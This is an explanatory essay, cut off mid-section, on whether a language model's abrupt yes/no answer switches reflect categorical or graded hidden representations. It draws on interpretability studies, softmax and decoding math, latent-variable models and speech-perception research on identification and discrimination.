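# Do Sharp Boundaries in a Model's Behaviour Show Categorical Representations Inside?

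## What a sharp boundary in behaviour is, and what might lie behind it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Suppose a researcher asks one whether water at 1 °C is "cold" or "hot", then repeats the question for each degree up to 60 °C. The model answers "cold" at every temperature up to 24 °C and "hot" at every temperature from 25 °C. A sharp boundary in behaviour is a jump like this one, where the answer changes completely in one step although the input rises steadily.

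The network may sort temperatures into two categories and then compute with the category. Or it could carry something close to the temperature itself through nearly all of its processing and divide it in two only at the end, because the question allows only two answers. Both networks would give the same sixty answers, so telling them apart requires interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks.

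### Terms

The sixty questions form a continuum, a series of inputs that differ by small steps along one dimension. The dimension could also be price, dose, or a gradual change in a speech sound. An identification function is a curve showing how often each input receives a given label. The switch point is where the majority answer changes, here between 24 and 25 °C.

Real identification functions are often less tidy. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) had five chat models sort the numbers from 4 to 20 by how many digits they have. The curve jumped at exactly 10 for Google's Gemma and at 11 to 12 for Alibaba's Qwen. Meta's Llama gave a gradual curve that never crossed one half, and two other models stayed flat near one half, giving no usable labels.

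Discrimination is the separate ability to tell two inputs apart, whatever their labels. A model that calls both 5 °C and 20 °C "cold" might still pick the warmer one every time. The smallest difference a system can reliably detect is its discrimination threshold. Psychologists use the term "categorical perception", which comes from research on speech, when people discriminate better between inputs on opposite sides of a category boundary than between inputs that are equally far apart on the same side.

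The network processes the question in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the input. This list is the hidden state. The image-processing network that Huang and Chang (2025) examined in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state; large language models have more of both. We can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and measure how far apart two inputs are at each layer.

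The readout is the later computation that turns a hidden state into an answer. For an early layer it includes all the layers that follow. For the last layer it is a single multiplication, which He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write as

ℓ(v) = h · w(v)

Here h is the last hidden state, and w(v) is a list of learned weights for the possible next token v (a word or piece of a word). The token's logit, ℓ(v) = h · w(v), is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. If the only permitted answers are "hot" and "cold", the top answer depends only on the difference between their logits, h · (w(hot) − w(cold)). The top answer is "hot" when this difference is above zero. A tiny change in h can move the difference from just below zero to just above, so two almost identical hidden states can produce different top answers.

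### Four insides for one flip

At least four arrangements of hidden states could produce the flip at 25 °C. They differ in how they represent the distinction between temperatures in the same category, such as 10 and 15 °C, which are both "cold".

| Inside | How the hidden states lie | Distance from 10 to 15 °C (both "cold") | Distance from 22 to 27 °C (one of each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Even spacing | Along a line or curve, with equal steps | As long as any other five-degree distance | The same |
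| (b) Stretched spacing | Along a line or curve, with longer steps near the boundary | Clearly present, but shorter | Longer |
| (c) Clusters with detail | In two groups, with temperatures still distinct inside each | Small, above zero | Large |
| (d) Category only | At two points, one for each label | Zero | The whole distance between the points |

A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a network represents a continuous quantity, whether the spacing between values is even or stretched.

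Whether steps are even depends on the scale used to measure them. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that logarithmic spacing fitted the hidden states in all 96 combinations of model, subject area and layer, and that linear spacing never fitted better. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling covers the same distance, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 30 and 60. The distance from 10 to 15 would then be about twice the distance from 22 to 27, even without a category boundary. Unequal steps are therefore weak evidence that a boundary stretches the distances around it. Stronger evidence would be a distance across the boundary that is larger than a smooth scale for the whole range predicts.

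There is no sharp line between stretched spacing, which researchers call warping, and clustering. If we added water at 24.5 °C to the series, its hidden state would fall somewhere in the middle of the long step on a stretched line. With two clusters, it would join one group or the other, because the gap between them is empty. A series in whole degrees cannot distinguish these cases.

The difference between clusters that keep finer detail and states that encode only the category is easier to miss, as an experiment with image classifiers shows. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took a standard set of pictures in ten classes, merged the classes in pairs so that airplanes and dogs, for instance, shared one label, and trained a network on only the five merged labels. Its last-layer hidden states formed five tight clusters, as expected if the network had kept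 only the label. Inside each cluster, however, the two original classes still formed separate groups, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. A clustering method that never saw the original labels recovered these groups well enough to support a ten-way classifier with over 93% accuracy on new pictures.

In the limiting case, a state carries only the category. Goldstone and Hendrickson (2009), in *Categorical perception*, a review of the psychology, describe this as a step function, in which the signal grows with no effect on perception until it reaches a threshold, and then perception changes suddenly. The closest real networks come to this is neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's last-layer states to shrink towards one point per class late in training. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, measured it in small image classifiers as the ratio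 of the spread within classes to the spread between them. Over training, this ratio fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on pictures of handwritten digits and from 21.3 to 0.034 on a set of colour photographs. Very little spread within classes remained, but Yang and colleagues found their hidden subgroups in this sort of remaining spread.

These classifiers were trained only to name the class. A language model also has to continue sentences in which 3 °C and 20 °C lead to quite different words, and its predictions would be worse if it lost the difference. Category-only states therefore seem the least likely of the four in a language model, at least before the last layers. This expectation is based on how such models learn, and a network could still violate it for a particular quantity.

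Cacioli came close to testing the water example directly, using temperatures from −20 to 100 °C in six language models. Cacioli measured the distance between the hidden states for every pair of temperatures and compared the pattern with several templates. In one template, distance grows smoothly with the difference in (logarithmic) magnitude. Another adds a fixed extra distance to each pair that straddles the boundary, which Cacioli placed at about 22 °C. The smooth template fitted better on average in all six models, which favours even spacing over spacing that stretches at the boundary.

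I would not rely too heavily on this, because the extra distance had a preset size, so the template could have missed a weaker stretch. If a model's own switch point was at 30 °C, its stretch would also have been in the wrong place for the template.

 Cacioli also cautions that "hot" and "cold" have a fuzzy border that depends on context.

The same comparison gave the opposite result for digits. At the step from 9 to 10, the template with extra distance fit better in all six models, at every middle layer Cacioli chose for the test. Yet only Gemma and Qwen could label the two sides. Stretching can therefore occur inside a model without a matching boundary in its answers, and the temperature result suggests that stretching need not accompany a familiar pair of category words.

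Speech researchers have faced the same ambiguity with human listeners. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022) separates three stages: encoding the sound, assigning it to a category, and choosing a response. A steep identification function can arise because the encoding is already categorical, or because the listener hears fine differences but applies a strict cut-off when assigning the category. Or every stage before the response may be graded, and the listener answers "b" every time to a sound that seems 60% like a "b" because "b" is the more likely option. These explanations are not mutually exclusive. According to *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, researchers have long considered the compromise that listeners have both a continuous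 and a categorical mode of perception.

### Present, used, expressed

Claims that a model "represents" temperature, or only "hot" and "cold", often conflate three questions. The first is whether a hidden state contains finer information about temperature, so that an outside observer could recover it. The second is whether the model uses that information, meaning that changing it would change later computation. The third is whether the model's answer expresses it.

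Researchers usually test whether a model's hidden states contain information about a property of the input by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from those states. A successful probe shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about brains, using a thermostat as an example. A gauge sends current down a wire, and a heater turns on or off in response. Someone who measures the strength of the current may be able to work out what the gauge registered, but if the heater responds to the timing of pulses instead, that strength doesn't affect the heater. To test whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing activations during a run and observing the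 output.

A model can fail to express information even when its last hidden state contains it. He et al. gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to a small language model from early in its training, and its readout scored the incorrect "is" above "are". When they applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. The hidden state therefore already contained the information needed for the correct choice, but the early readout failed to extract it.

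Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, put the chain from hidden state to answer in a formula. Let Z be the fact of interest, R the last hidden state, S the logits of the candidate answers, and A the top-scoring answer. Then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | A)

where H stands for the uncertainty about Z that remains once one knows the item after the bar. The model computes S from R alone and A from S alone, so neither step can add information about Z, though either can lose some.

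Their example shows that information may be lost only at the final choice between logits. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the two logits be 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is then −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model gives the same answer every time, but the second logit still determines Z exactly. Likewise, in the water question, the model may answer "cold" at both 5 °C and 20 °C while the gap between the two logits differs a good deal. A probe that outperforms the model's answers therefore does not show that the readout lost information before the final choice.

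Conversely, a model can have an orderly internal layout without the matching competence. The two models in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* had orderly logarithmic layouts for durations and spatial distances, but performed at chance when asked to compare durations or distances.

### One network, several verdicts

The answers to these questions can differ between layers. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that collapse grew stronger with depth, so a single classifier can keep plenty of detail in its early layers but little beyond the category in its final ones. In Cacioli's language models, the extra distance at the digit boundary appeared only in the middle layers.

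The layers where a probe best recovers a quantity can also differ from the layers where that quantity affects the answer. Huang and Chang trained a network to count objects in an image, then copied activations from one run into another. In the middle layers, copying the activations of a single object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although a probe recovered the count only poorly from such activations. In the final layers, the probe exceeded 90% accuracy on them, but copying them had no effect, apparently because the network had already moved the count elsewhere.

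Mistaking one kind of internal representation for another means being wrong about which variable the model computes with, which leads to wrong predictions. Suppose the question changes from drinking water to bath water, and the switch point moves to 35 °C. A network that represents temperature can apply a new threshold to the same hidden states, but one that represents only "cold" or "hot" must form different states, because the old ones don't record the temperature. The same mistake can make edits go wrong. A researcher who tries to flip a supposed hot/cold switch may instead be setting a particular temperature, which affects every other answer that depends on it.

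Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) note in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* that interventions on language models have largely targeted discrete features such as grammatical number. They instead studied verb bias, a graded measure of how strongly a verb tends to go with one sentence structure rather than another. When they edited activations towards different values of verb bias, the model's preferences between structures shifted systematically, which is evidence that the model uses verb bias as well as representing it.

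## How a continuous quantity produces an abrupt answer

The steps between the last hidden state and the printed word are enough to turn a steadily rising temperature into a sudden switch from "cold" to "hot".

### From an internal value to a word

Let x be the internal value, the quantity that the last hidden state carries about the input. To keep the numbers simple, let x run from 0 to 10, and let the question be whether it is high, with "yes" and "no" as the only permitted answers. In the simplest case, the difference between the two logits grows in a straight line with x:

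ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no) = k(x − c)

The criterion c is the value of x at which the two logits are equal. The gain k is how much the difference between the logits grows per unit of x.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It divides each logit by a setting called the temperature, T (no relation to the water), raises e to that power, and divides by the total over the permitted answers. For two answers this works out as

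p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − c)/T))

where p is the probability of "yes". The software then has to pick a word. If it samples, it draws "yes" with probability p. If it uses greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable answer, which is "yes" whenever x is above c.

Suppose that c is 5 and T is 1.

| Gain k | Decoding | "Yes" at x = 4 | "Yes" at x = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Sampling | 38% | 62% |
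| 0.5 | Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | Sampling | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 5 | Greedy | 0% | 100% |

The internal values are the same in every row. With the low gain, p rises only from about 0.38 to 0.62, but greedy decoding turns this into a complete switch. It would also switch the answer between x = 4.99 and x = 5.01, where p rises only from 0.499 to 0.501. With the high gain, p rises from about 0.007 to 0.993, so the answers switch almost completely even with sampling.

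### What steepness measures

Gain and temperature enter the formula only as the ratio k/T, so a gain of 0.5 at a temperature of 0.1 gives the same curve as a gain of 5 at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero. Someone who sees only the sampled answers can't tell a steep readout from a low temperature.

Noise, by contrast, can make an abrupt cutoff look gradual. Suppose the software decodes greedily, but x varies a little from trial to trial because each trial puts the number into a different sentence. If the errors follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) of scale s, the share of "yes" answers is 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − c)/s)). This is the earlier formula with s in place of T/k. With s = 2, a strict cutoff applied to a noisy value gives the same shallow curve as the first row of the table.

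The same ambiguity makes shallow curves hard to interpret in people. Apfelbaum and colleagues point out that a shallow curve can come from a listener who hears every sound as fully "b" or fully "p" but mishears some near the boundary, or from one who hears a sound as 60% "b" and answers "b" on 60% of trials. They describe a 2018 eye-tracking experiment in which younger children had shallower identification curves than older children, even though the younger children's eye movements showed less sensitivity to differences within a category. Steepness therefore depends on gain, noise and decoding as well as representation, and a curve alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

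Greedy decoding also discards useful information in the probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language models grade pairs of responses from 1 to 9. They scored each response by either its most probable grade or the average of all nine grades, weighted by probability. The most probable grades were tied in 17% of comparisons for OpenAI's GPT-4o and in 35% for a small Llama model. In those ties, using the average still identified the better response 72% and 69% of the time, respectively.

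Written reasoning can sharpen a model's answer before it is given. When Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation first, the probabilities bunched more tightly around one grade. For GPT-4o grading single responses on one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning. If the written explanation includes "this is fairly hot", the answer is likely to be "hot", however close the decision was beforehand.

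### A rival with one bit inside

The system described so far, the graded system, keeps x until the end and then answers "yes" with probability p. A one-bit system instead sets an internal bit to 1 with the same probability p for each input, discards x, and answers "yes" if the bit is 1.

At every x, both systems answer "yes" with probability p. A yes/no answer has no other statistical property, so single answers from the two systems have the same distribution. Repetition doesn't help. In n independent trials at the same x, the probability of exactly m "yes" answers is

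C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

for both systems, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m trials out of n. A million answers would pin down p very precisely and still favour neither system. Under greedy decoding p becomes 0 or 1, and the one-bit system simply sets its bit whenever x exceeds 5.

The one-bit system needs a source of chance, which a language model does not always provide. As Cacioli notes, a model computes the same hidden states whenever it reads the same input. The bit can vary if the researcher changes the wording or the model samples reasoning before it answers. But if the model answers one fixed prompt directly, the bit is fixed too, and sampling many answers amounts to measuring the logits. The equivalence therefore applies most clearly to greedy answers, averages over wordings, and answers that follow written reasoning.

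Psychologists face a similar problem when they explain test scores by a latent (unobserved) variable, as they often do. In a latent-class model people belong to separate groups, while in a factor model they differ by degree. Lubke and Neale explain in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors* (2006) that a model with K classes and a model with K − 1 factors can fit the same covariances (unstandardised correlations) equally well. They trace the result to a 1987 book by Bartholomew and to Molenaar and von Eye's *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994).

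A model with two classes and a model with one continuous factor can give the same covariances between tests. Suppose a share π of people belong to the first class, the average score on test i differs by dᵢ between the classes, and the tests are unrelated within each class. The covariance between tests i and j is then π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ. In a model with one factor of unit variance, the covariance is λᵢλⱼ, where λᵢ is the strength of the factor's effect on test i. Setting λᵢ = dᵢ√(π(1 − π)) makes the two expressions equal for every pair of tests.

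The full scores, though, contain more information than their covariances. Lubke and Neale simulated people with ten scores each, drawn from known classes, factors or mixtures of the two. They could usually identify the right kind of model by comparing how well each fitted the raw scores, provided that the classes were far enough apart and the samples large enough. In *On the Relation Between the Linear Factor Model and the Latent Profile Model*, Halpin, Dolan and colleagues (2011) likewise found that the two models generally stop giving equivalent estimates when researchers fit them to the whole joint distribution. A single yes/no answer lacks this extra information, so a researcher needs a richer response, or several responses about the same input, to tell the graded system from the one-bit system.

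The choice may also be less stark than these two systems suggest. *Kinds versus continua* (Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2016), a review of psychiatric diagnosis, concludes that the categorical and continuous hypotheses are not mutually exclusive and don't cover all the possibilities. In neural networks, for example, representations can form clusters that keep finer detail inside them.

### Observations that separate them

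Recording the logits is the most direct option. With k = 0.5, the graded system has a logit difference of 0.5 at x = 6 and 2 at x = 9, although greedy decoding gives "yes" for both. The one-bit system has only two possible logit differences, one for each value of the bit. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) call a sampled yes/no verdict a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it.

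Hidden states can differ even when they produce equal logits. Gulati and Wunder asked three open models whether their own answers to mathematics problems were correct, and compared the probability of "yes" with a probe trained on activations from the same moment. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the probe caught more errors than the probability of "yes" in all six combinations of model and problem set, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but the activations still contained usable information that was absent from the yes/no probability.

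When logits are unavailable, a rating can provide some of the same information. Apfelbaum and colleagues recommend having listeners mark a point on a line between "b" and "p". One listener may mark a point 60% of the way from "p" to "b" every time, and another may mark the "b" end on 60% of trials and the "p" end on the rest. Their average marks are the same, but the spread of the marks distinguishes the two listeners.

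Another test is to compare two numbers in the same category. The graded system can correctly answer which of 6 and 9 is larger, but the one-bit system has to guess if both inputs set the bit to 1. In Cacioli's experiments, four chat models answered "Which is larger?" correctly at least 99.9% of the time, including for pairs on the same side of the digit boundary. Two of them, Llama and Mistral, had given no usable labels for the categories themselves.

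After asking whether x is above 5, we can ask whether the same x is above 7. With a gain of 5, the graded system answers "yes" to this second question 0.7% of the time at x = 6 and almost always at x = 9. In the one-bit system, any two inputs that leave the same bit must produce the same mix of answers to every later question, so a reliable difference between their answers rules that system out.

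Swets, Tanner and Birdsall used a version of this test on vision in 1961, as Solomon (2007) recounts in *Contrast discrimination*. Observers said which of four intervals contained a faint target, then named a second choice. If an undetected target leaves no trace, the second choice after a wrong first one is a guess among three and should be right a third of the time. The observers did better than that. Replications have been mixed. In Solomon's own experiment at the limit of detection, the results for two of three observers agreed with the 1961 finding. The third observer was Solomon himself, and his second choices looked like guesses, possibly because he picked them more or less at random. Failing a second question is therefore weaker evidence than passing one, since the detail may be present but unused.

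Evidence against one discrete-state model doesn't necessarily rule out others. Voormann, Meyer-Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Do moments of inattention during study cause the error-speed effect for targets*, had 89 people judge whether single words were old or new, and later pick the old word from a pair. The more quickly people had misjudged a word, the more likely they were to get it wrong again. This contradicts a well-known discrete-state model in which every error is a blind guess. But another discrete-state model, in which people can enter a wrong state such as "definitely new" for an old word, can produce the same pattern.

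Asking a second question with a different cutoff therefore shows a minimum number of states, but doesn't by itself establish a continuum. If a system reliably places inputs on the correct sides of cutoffs at 5 and 7, it has at least three distinguishable states. With n different cutoffs, it needs at least n + 1. The evidence for a continuum gets stronger as the cutoffs get closer together and the system still places inputs correctly.

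### Moving the cutoff

The researcher can also request a new cutoff, such as "say yes only above 7". The graded system can change c and apply it to the same x, which slides the whole curve to the right. The one-bit system can only change how it responds to its bit. If it now says "yes" with probability a when the bit is 1 and b when the bit is 0, its new curve is

b + (a − b)p(x)

where p(x) is the old curve. This can squash the old curve vertically or turn it upside down, but can't slide it sideways.

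However, a moved switch point isn't enough to tell the systems apart. Suppose the one-bit system says "yes" on 60% of trials when the bit is 1, and never when it is 0. Its new curve, 0.6p(x), crosses one half where p(x) is 0.83. With a gain of 0.5 that happens at x = 8.2, so the switch point has moved more than three units even though the system still holds only one bit. We can still recognise the one-bit system here because its curve never rises above 60%. With a gain of 5, the same change would move the switch point only to 5.3. The strongest evidence for a graded value is a curve that keeps its full height while its switch point moves to the position set by the instruction.

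Memory researchers apply similar algebra when they vary people's willingness to call a word "old" and plot correct "old" responses against false ones. The plot should be a straight line if memory states are discrete and a curve if the evidence is continuous. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* reports that basic memory experiments almost always find curves, though it describes problems with relying on the shape alone. In *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words*, where people judged two words at once, discrete-state models accounted for the results better. The article suggests that such states may be based on a continuous signal that the task and response format divide.

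### What the order of the prompt allows

Most language models are transformers that process text from left to right, so the hidden states at each word depend only on that word and the words before it. In the prompt "The water is at 22 °C. Is it above 21 °C?", the question therefore has no effect on the states for the first sentence. A researcher can follow that sentence with a hundred different questions, each in a separate prompt, and the states for the sentence will be exactly the same every time. Experiments on people can't do this, because answering one question changes a person's state before the next question.

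When the model reads the question, it can get the water's temperature only from the states of the first sentence. If it correctly answers whether the water is above 15, above 21 and above 23 °C, and does as well for other temperatures, those states must jointly distinguish each temperature from its neighbours. This inference fails if the question comes first, because the model could then form a new category for each question as it reads the number. Even a system that stored only one bit could answer correctly by setting that bit according to the cutoff it had been given.

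"Jointly" matters because the first sentence has hidden states at every layer. As the model processes the question, each layer can draw on the states that the layer below computed for the first sentence. The lowest states encode little more than the written words, so "22" and "23" already differ there. A network could reduce the temperature to "cold" from its tenth layer upwards and still answer all the questions, using detail it had already taken from lower layers. Correct answers show that the detail is available somewhere and that the model can use it. To find out which layer supplies it, a researcher has to examine or change the states layer by layer.

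### Edges that come from the question

The way a researcher poses a question can create or move an edge, as can decoding and scoring rules such as exact match. The simplest case is forced choice. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to "lukewarm", 2% to "hot" and 1% to "cold". If only "hot" and "cold" count, the probability of "hot" becomes two thirds, and greedy decoding reports "hot" every time. Allowing "lukewarm" as an answer would replace the single edge between "cold" and "hot" with two, one on each side of "lukewarm".

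The question format can also shift the criterion. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) gave five models 210 statements about values and asked for either a rating from 0 to 10 or a yes/no answer. The models supported 74.5% of the statements when ratings above the midpoint counted as support, but only 60.7% in the yes/no format. They classed 23.2% of news headlines as positive when asked whether the headlines were positive, but 59.3% when asked whether the same headlines were negative, with "no" counted as positive. A switch point measured with one way of asking may therefore not hold for another.

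Forced choice doesn't always distort the result. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play 50 characters, who either chose one of three ways of handling their emotions or rated all three from 1 to 5. The links between personality and strategy were largely the same in both formats.

Answer order also affects the switch point. If a model favours whichever option comes first, its logit difference becomes k(x − c) + b when "yes" is first and k(x − c) − b when "no" is first. The switch point moves to c − b/k in the first case and c + b/k in the second. Researchers usually average the two orders to cancel the bias, but with a steep readout this can turn the curve into a staircase. For c = 5, k = 5 and b = 10, the averaged curve has steps at 3 and 7 rather than at the true criterion of 5, and it is flat at one half between them. If the bias is large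 enough, the flat stretch covers the whole range, as Cacioli found with Mistral on the digit question.

Rewording a prompt can change both gain and criterion. Cacioli asked about the digit boundary in three ways, and only Qwen switched at nearly the same number each time. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, model such effects with a logistic formula like the one above. Each version of a grading prompt (the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms) has its own slope and cutoffs between grades, while all versions share one hidden quality score for each text. The formula is useful for describing the effects of wording, but it can't show that the hidden score is continuous, because it assumes so.

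Rating scales also have cutoffs. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing the range of the scale moved 18.2% of texts into a different category, and changing whether it included negative numbers moved 20.3%. If the model used the same internal score for every scale, its grades on any two scales should agree almost perfectly after conversion. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found high agreement on fairly objective tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, but much lower agreement on open-ended judgments of quality, especially for weaker models. In those cases, a new scale may change the internal score as well as the cutoffs the model applies to it.

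## The identification and discrimination test from speech research

Yes/no labels alone can't show whether a system is graded or one-bit, but adding a separate measure of discrimination might. Speech researchers have combined the two since the 1950s, when a group at Haskins Laboratories in the United States began to synthesise syllables that changed in small, equal steps.

### Two curves

Liberman and colleagues (1957) tested whether listeners discriminate two sounds better when a phoneme boundary lies between them than when the sounds differ by the same amount within one phoneme. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words, such as the "b" and "d" in "bad" and "dad". Their syllables formed a 14-step continuum and differed only in the second formant transition, a quick glide in one of the voice's resonances as the consonant gives way to the vowel. Listeners heard "b" at one end,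 "d" in the middle and "g" at the other.

In one task, listeners labelled single syllables. Goldstone and Hendrickson describe a rapid change in labels from "b" to "d" around the fourth step, and another from "d" to "g" around the ninth or tenth. In the other task, called ABX, listeners heard two different syllables, A and B, then a third, X, and said which of the two X repeated. Guessing gives 50% correct. A and B were one, two or three steps apart. Accuracy rose with distance, but at every distance it peaked near the phoneme boundaries.

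Liberman and colleagues concluded that a listener's phoneme categories influence which sounds the listener can tell apart. The Haskins group later went further and proposed that listeners convert speech into a discrete code early and irreversibly, which would be the category-only arrangement.

Most later experiments use a simpler continuum, which varies voice onset time. When a speaker says "ba" or "pa", the lips open with a small burst of noise, and then the vocal folds start to vibrate. Voice onset time is the delay between the two, close to 0 milliseconds for a typical English "b" and 40 or more for a typical "p". The switch point usually lies near 20 milliseconds for "b" and "p", about 35 for "d" and "t", and about 42 for "g" and "k", so it isn't simply the middle of whatever range the listener hears.

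### Predicting discrimination from labels

The Haskins group's theory makes an exact prediction for the ABX task. Suppose a listener silently labels A, B and X and forgets everything else about them. The listener then picks whichever of A and B has the same label as X, or guesses if A and B have the same label.

Let p₁ be the probability that the listener labels one of the two sounds "b", and p₂ the probability for the other sound. Suppose X repeats the first sound. With probability p₁(1 − p₂), the first sound gets the label "b" and the second doesn't, and the listener is then right if X also gets "b", which has probability p₁. With probability (1 − p₁)p₂ the labels are the other way round, and the listener is right with probability 1 − p₁. The remaining trials are guesses, of which half succeed. The total is

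½[1 − p₁(1 − p₂) − (1 − p₁)p₂] + p₁²(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)²p₂ = ½ + (p₁ − ½)(p₁ − p₂)

If X repeats the second sound instead, p₁ and p₂ change places. Averaging the two cases gives

P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5(p₁ − p₂)²

If two sounds on opposite sides of the boundary are labelled "b" with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, the predicted discrimination accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.905. For two sounds on the same side, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.95, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.501, which is practically chance.

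Listeners have regularly done better than this within categories, and no experiment has met the strict standard that people can discriminate only sounds they label differently. Supporters of categorical perception tended to play down the mismatch and point out that the predicted and observed curves had similar shapes, with peaks in about the same place. Around 1970, Fujisaki and Kawashima proposed as a compromise that a listener who has given A and B the same label consults a fading memory of the sounds instead of guessing. This would explain why, as Goldstone and Hendrickson report, labels predict discrimination better the longer people have to remember the sounds.

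### The signal-detection criticism

Macmillan, Kaplan and Creelman (1977) questioned the prediction itself, which assumes that the listener has only a few discrete internal states to compare. They replaced this assumption with signal detection theory, in which each presentation of a sound produces a noisy value on a continuous scale. The listener's label depends on which side of a cutoff the value falls. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average values that two sounds produce, divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

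Suppose a listener's encoding has no categories. Four sounds lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the internal scale, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and the listener says "p" when the noisy value is above 0. If the noise follows a bell curve, the listener says "p" to the four sounds on 7%, 31%, 69% and 93% of trials. The labels change fastest in the middle, by 38 percentage points against 24 on either side. But converting each percentage back into a position on the bell curve recovers the original four values, so the sensitivity derived from labelling is 1 at every step. Measuring discrimination directly would give the same result, because both tasks use the same values with the same noise.

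| Neighbouring sounds | Share labelled "p" | d′ | ABX score if the listener compares only labels | ABX score if the listener uses the full values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 and −0.5 | 7% and 31% | 1 | 53% | 60% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 31% and 69% | 1 | 57% | 60% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 69% and 93% | 1 | 53% | 60% |

The last column uses Macmillan and colleagues' analysis of ABX, in which the listener judges the order of A and B and then which of them X is. With Φ for the area under the bell curve up to a given point, the score is

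Φ(d′/√2)Φ(d′/2) + [1 − Φ(d′/√2)][1 − Φ(d′/2)]

Labelling and discrimination thus agree perfectly in a system that is continuous throughout, so their agreement doesn't show categories. Macmillan and colleagues proposed defining categorical perception as this agreement, and noted that it doesn't require a peak in discrimination at the boundary. The agreement does show that naming adds little noise of its own. On many sensory scales naming seems to add more, since people can discriminate far more values than they can reliably name.

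In the fourth column of the table, the same listener, with evenly spaced encoding, produces a peak at the boundary by comparing labels in the ABX task. With the sounds two units of noise apart, a listener who compares labels would score 51%, 73% and 51%, while one who uses the full values would score 79% throughout. A peak can therefore come from stretched encoding or from the listener's strategy.

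### Memory and strategy

ABX encourages listeners to use labels, because they have to remember A and B until X arrives. Apfelbaum and colleagues review evidence that memory for the sound itself may fade faster than memory for its label. They also describe a study by Pisoni and Tash (1974) in which people took longer to judge two different sounds from the same category than two identical sounds, which suggests that they heard some of the difference within the category.

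Schouten, Gerrits and van Hessen (2003), in *The end of categorical perception as we know it*, argue that the link between labelling and discrimination depends heavily on bias in the discrimination task. ABX, for example, biases listeners towards answering that X matches B, the sound they heard more recently. When these researchers gave listeners the same stimuli in several tasks, discrimination within categories improved as memory load fell. In the least demanding task, discrimination was strong across all the stimuli and unrelated to the boundary. Longer pauses between sounds made the results look more categorical.

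A simpler task has the same effect. *Grouping in object recognition*, a paper mainly about how people identify letters, describes a version in which the listener hears one sound per trial and says whether it was A or B, and A and B stay the same for a whole block. The discrimination threshold for voice onset time is then far smaller and does not correlate with the category boundaries of the listener's language. Colour researchers can simplify the task further by showing two colours at once. According to Apfelbaum and colleagues, when Roberson and colleagues did so in 2009, the peak at the boundary disappeared.

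These results fit the two ABX columns of the table. Changing the task could shift the same people's results from one column to the other without changing how they encoded the sounds.

Uneven hearing can also produce a peak without categories. For example, a smooth acoustic change might pass the point where listeners can hear a gap between burst and voicing. Hary and Massaro (1982), who argue that the traditional results are not evidence for categorical perception, mention both memory limits and discontinuities like this one. Kuhl and Miller (1978) trained four chinchillas to respond differently to voice onset times of 0 and 80 milliseconds, then tested them on the values in between. The chinchillas' switch points did not differ significantly from those of four human listeners, though the chinchillas' curves were slightly less steep. Goldstone and Hendrickson add that four-month-old infants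 are more sensitive in the same regions as adults, and that languages may have placed their boundaries where hearing was already sharp.

### Measures other than a forced choice

Even if people hear differences within a category, these differences might vanish before the brain identifies a word. To check this, McMurray, Tanenhaus and Aslin (2002), in *Gradient effects of within-category phonetic variation on lexical access*, tracked the eye movements of 17 students as they listened to a word and clicked on the matching picture out of four, such as a bomb, a palm, a lamp and a ship. The critical words came from six pairs like "bomb" and "palm", and their first consonant had one of nine voice onset times, from 0 to 40 milliseconds in steps of 5. Each student heard every step of every pair ten times, plus an equal number of filler words, for a total of 1,080 trials.

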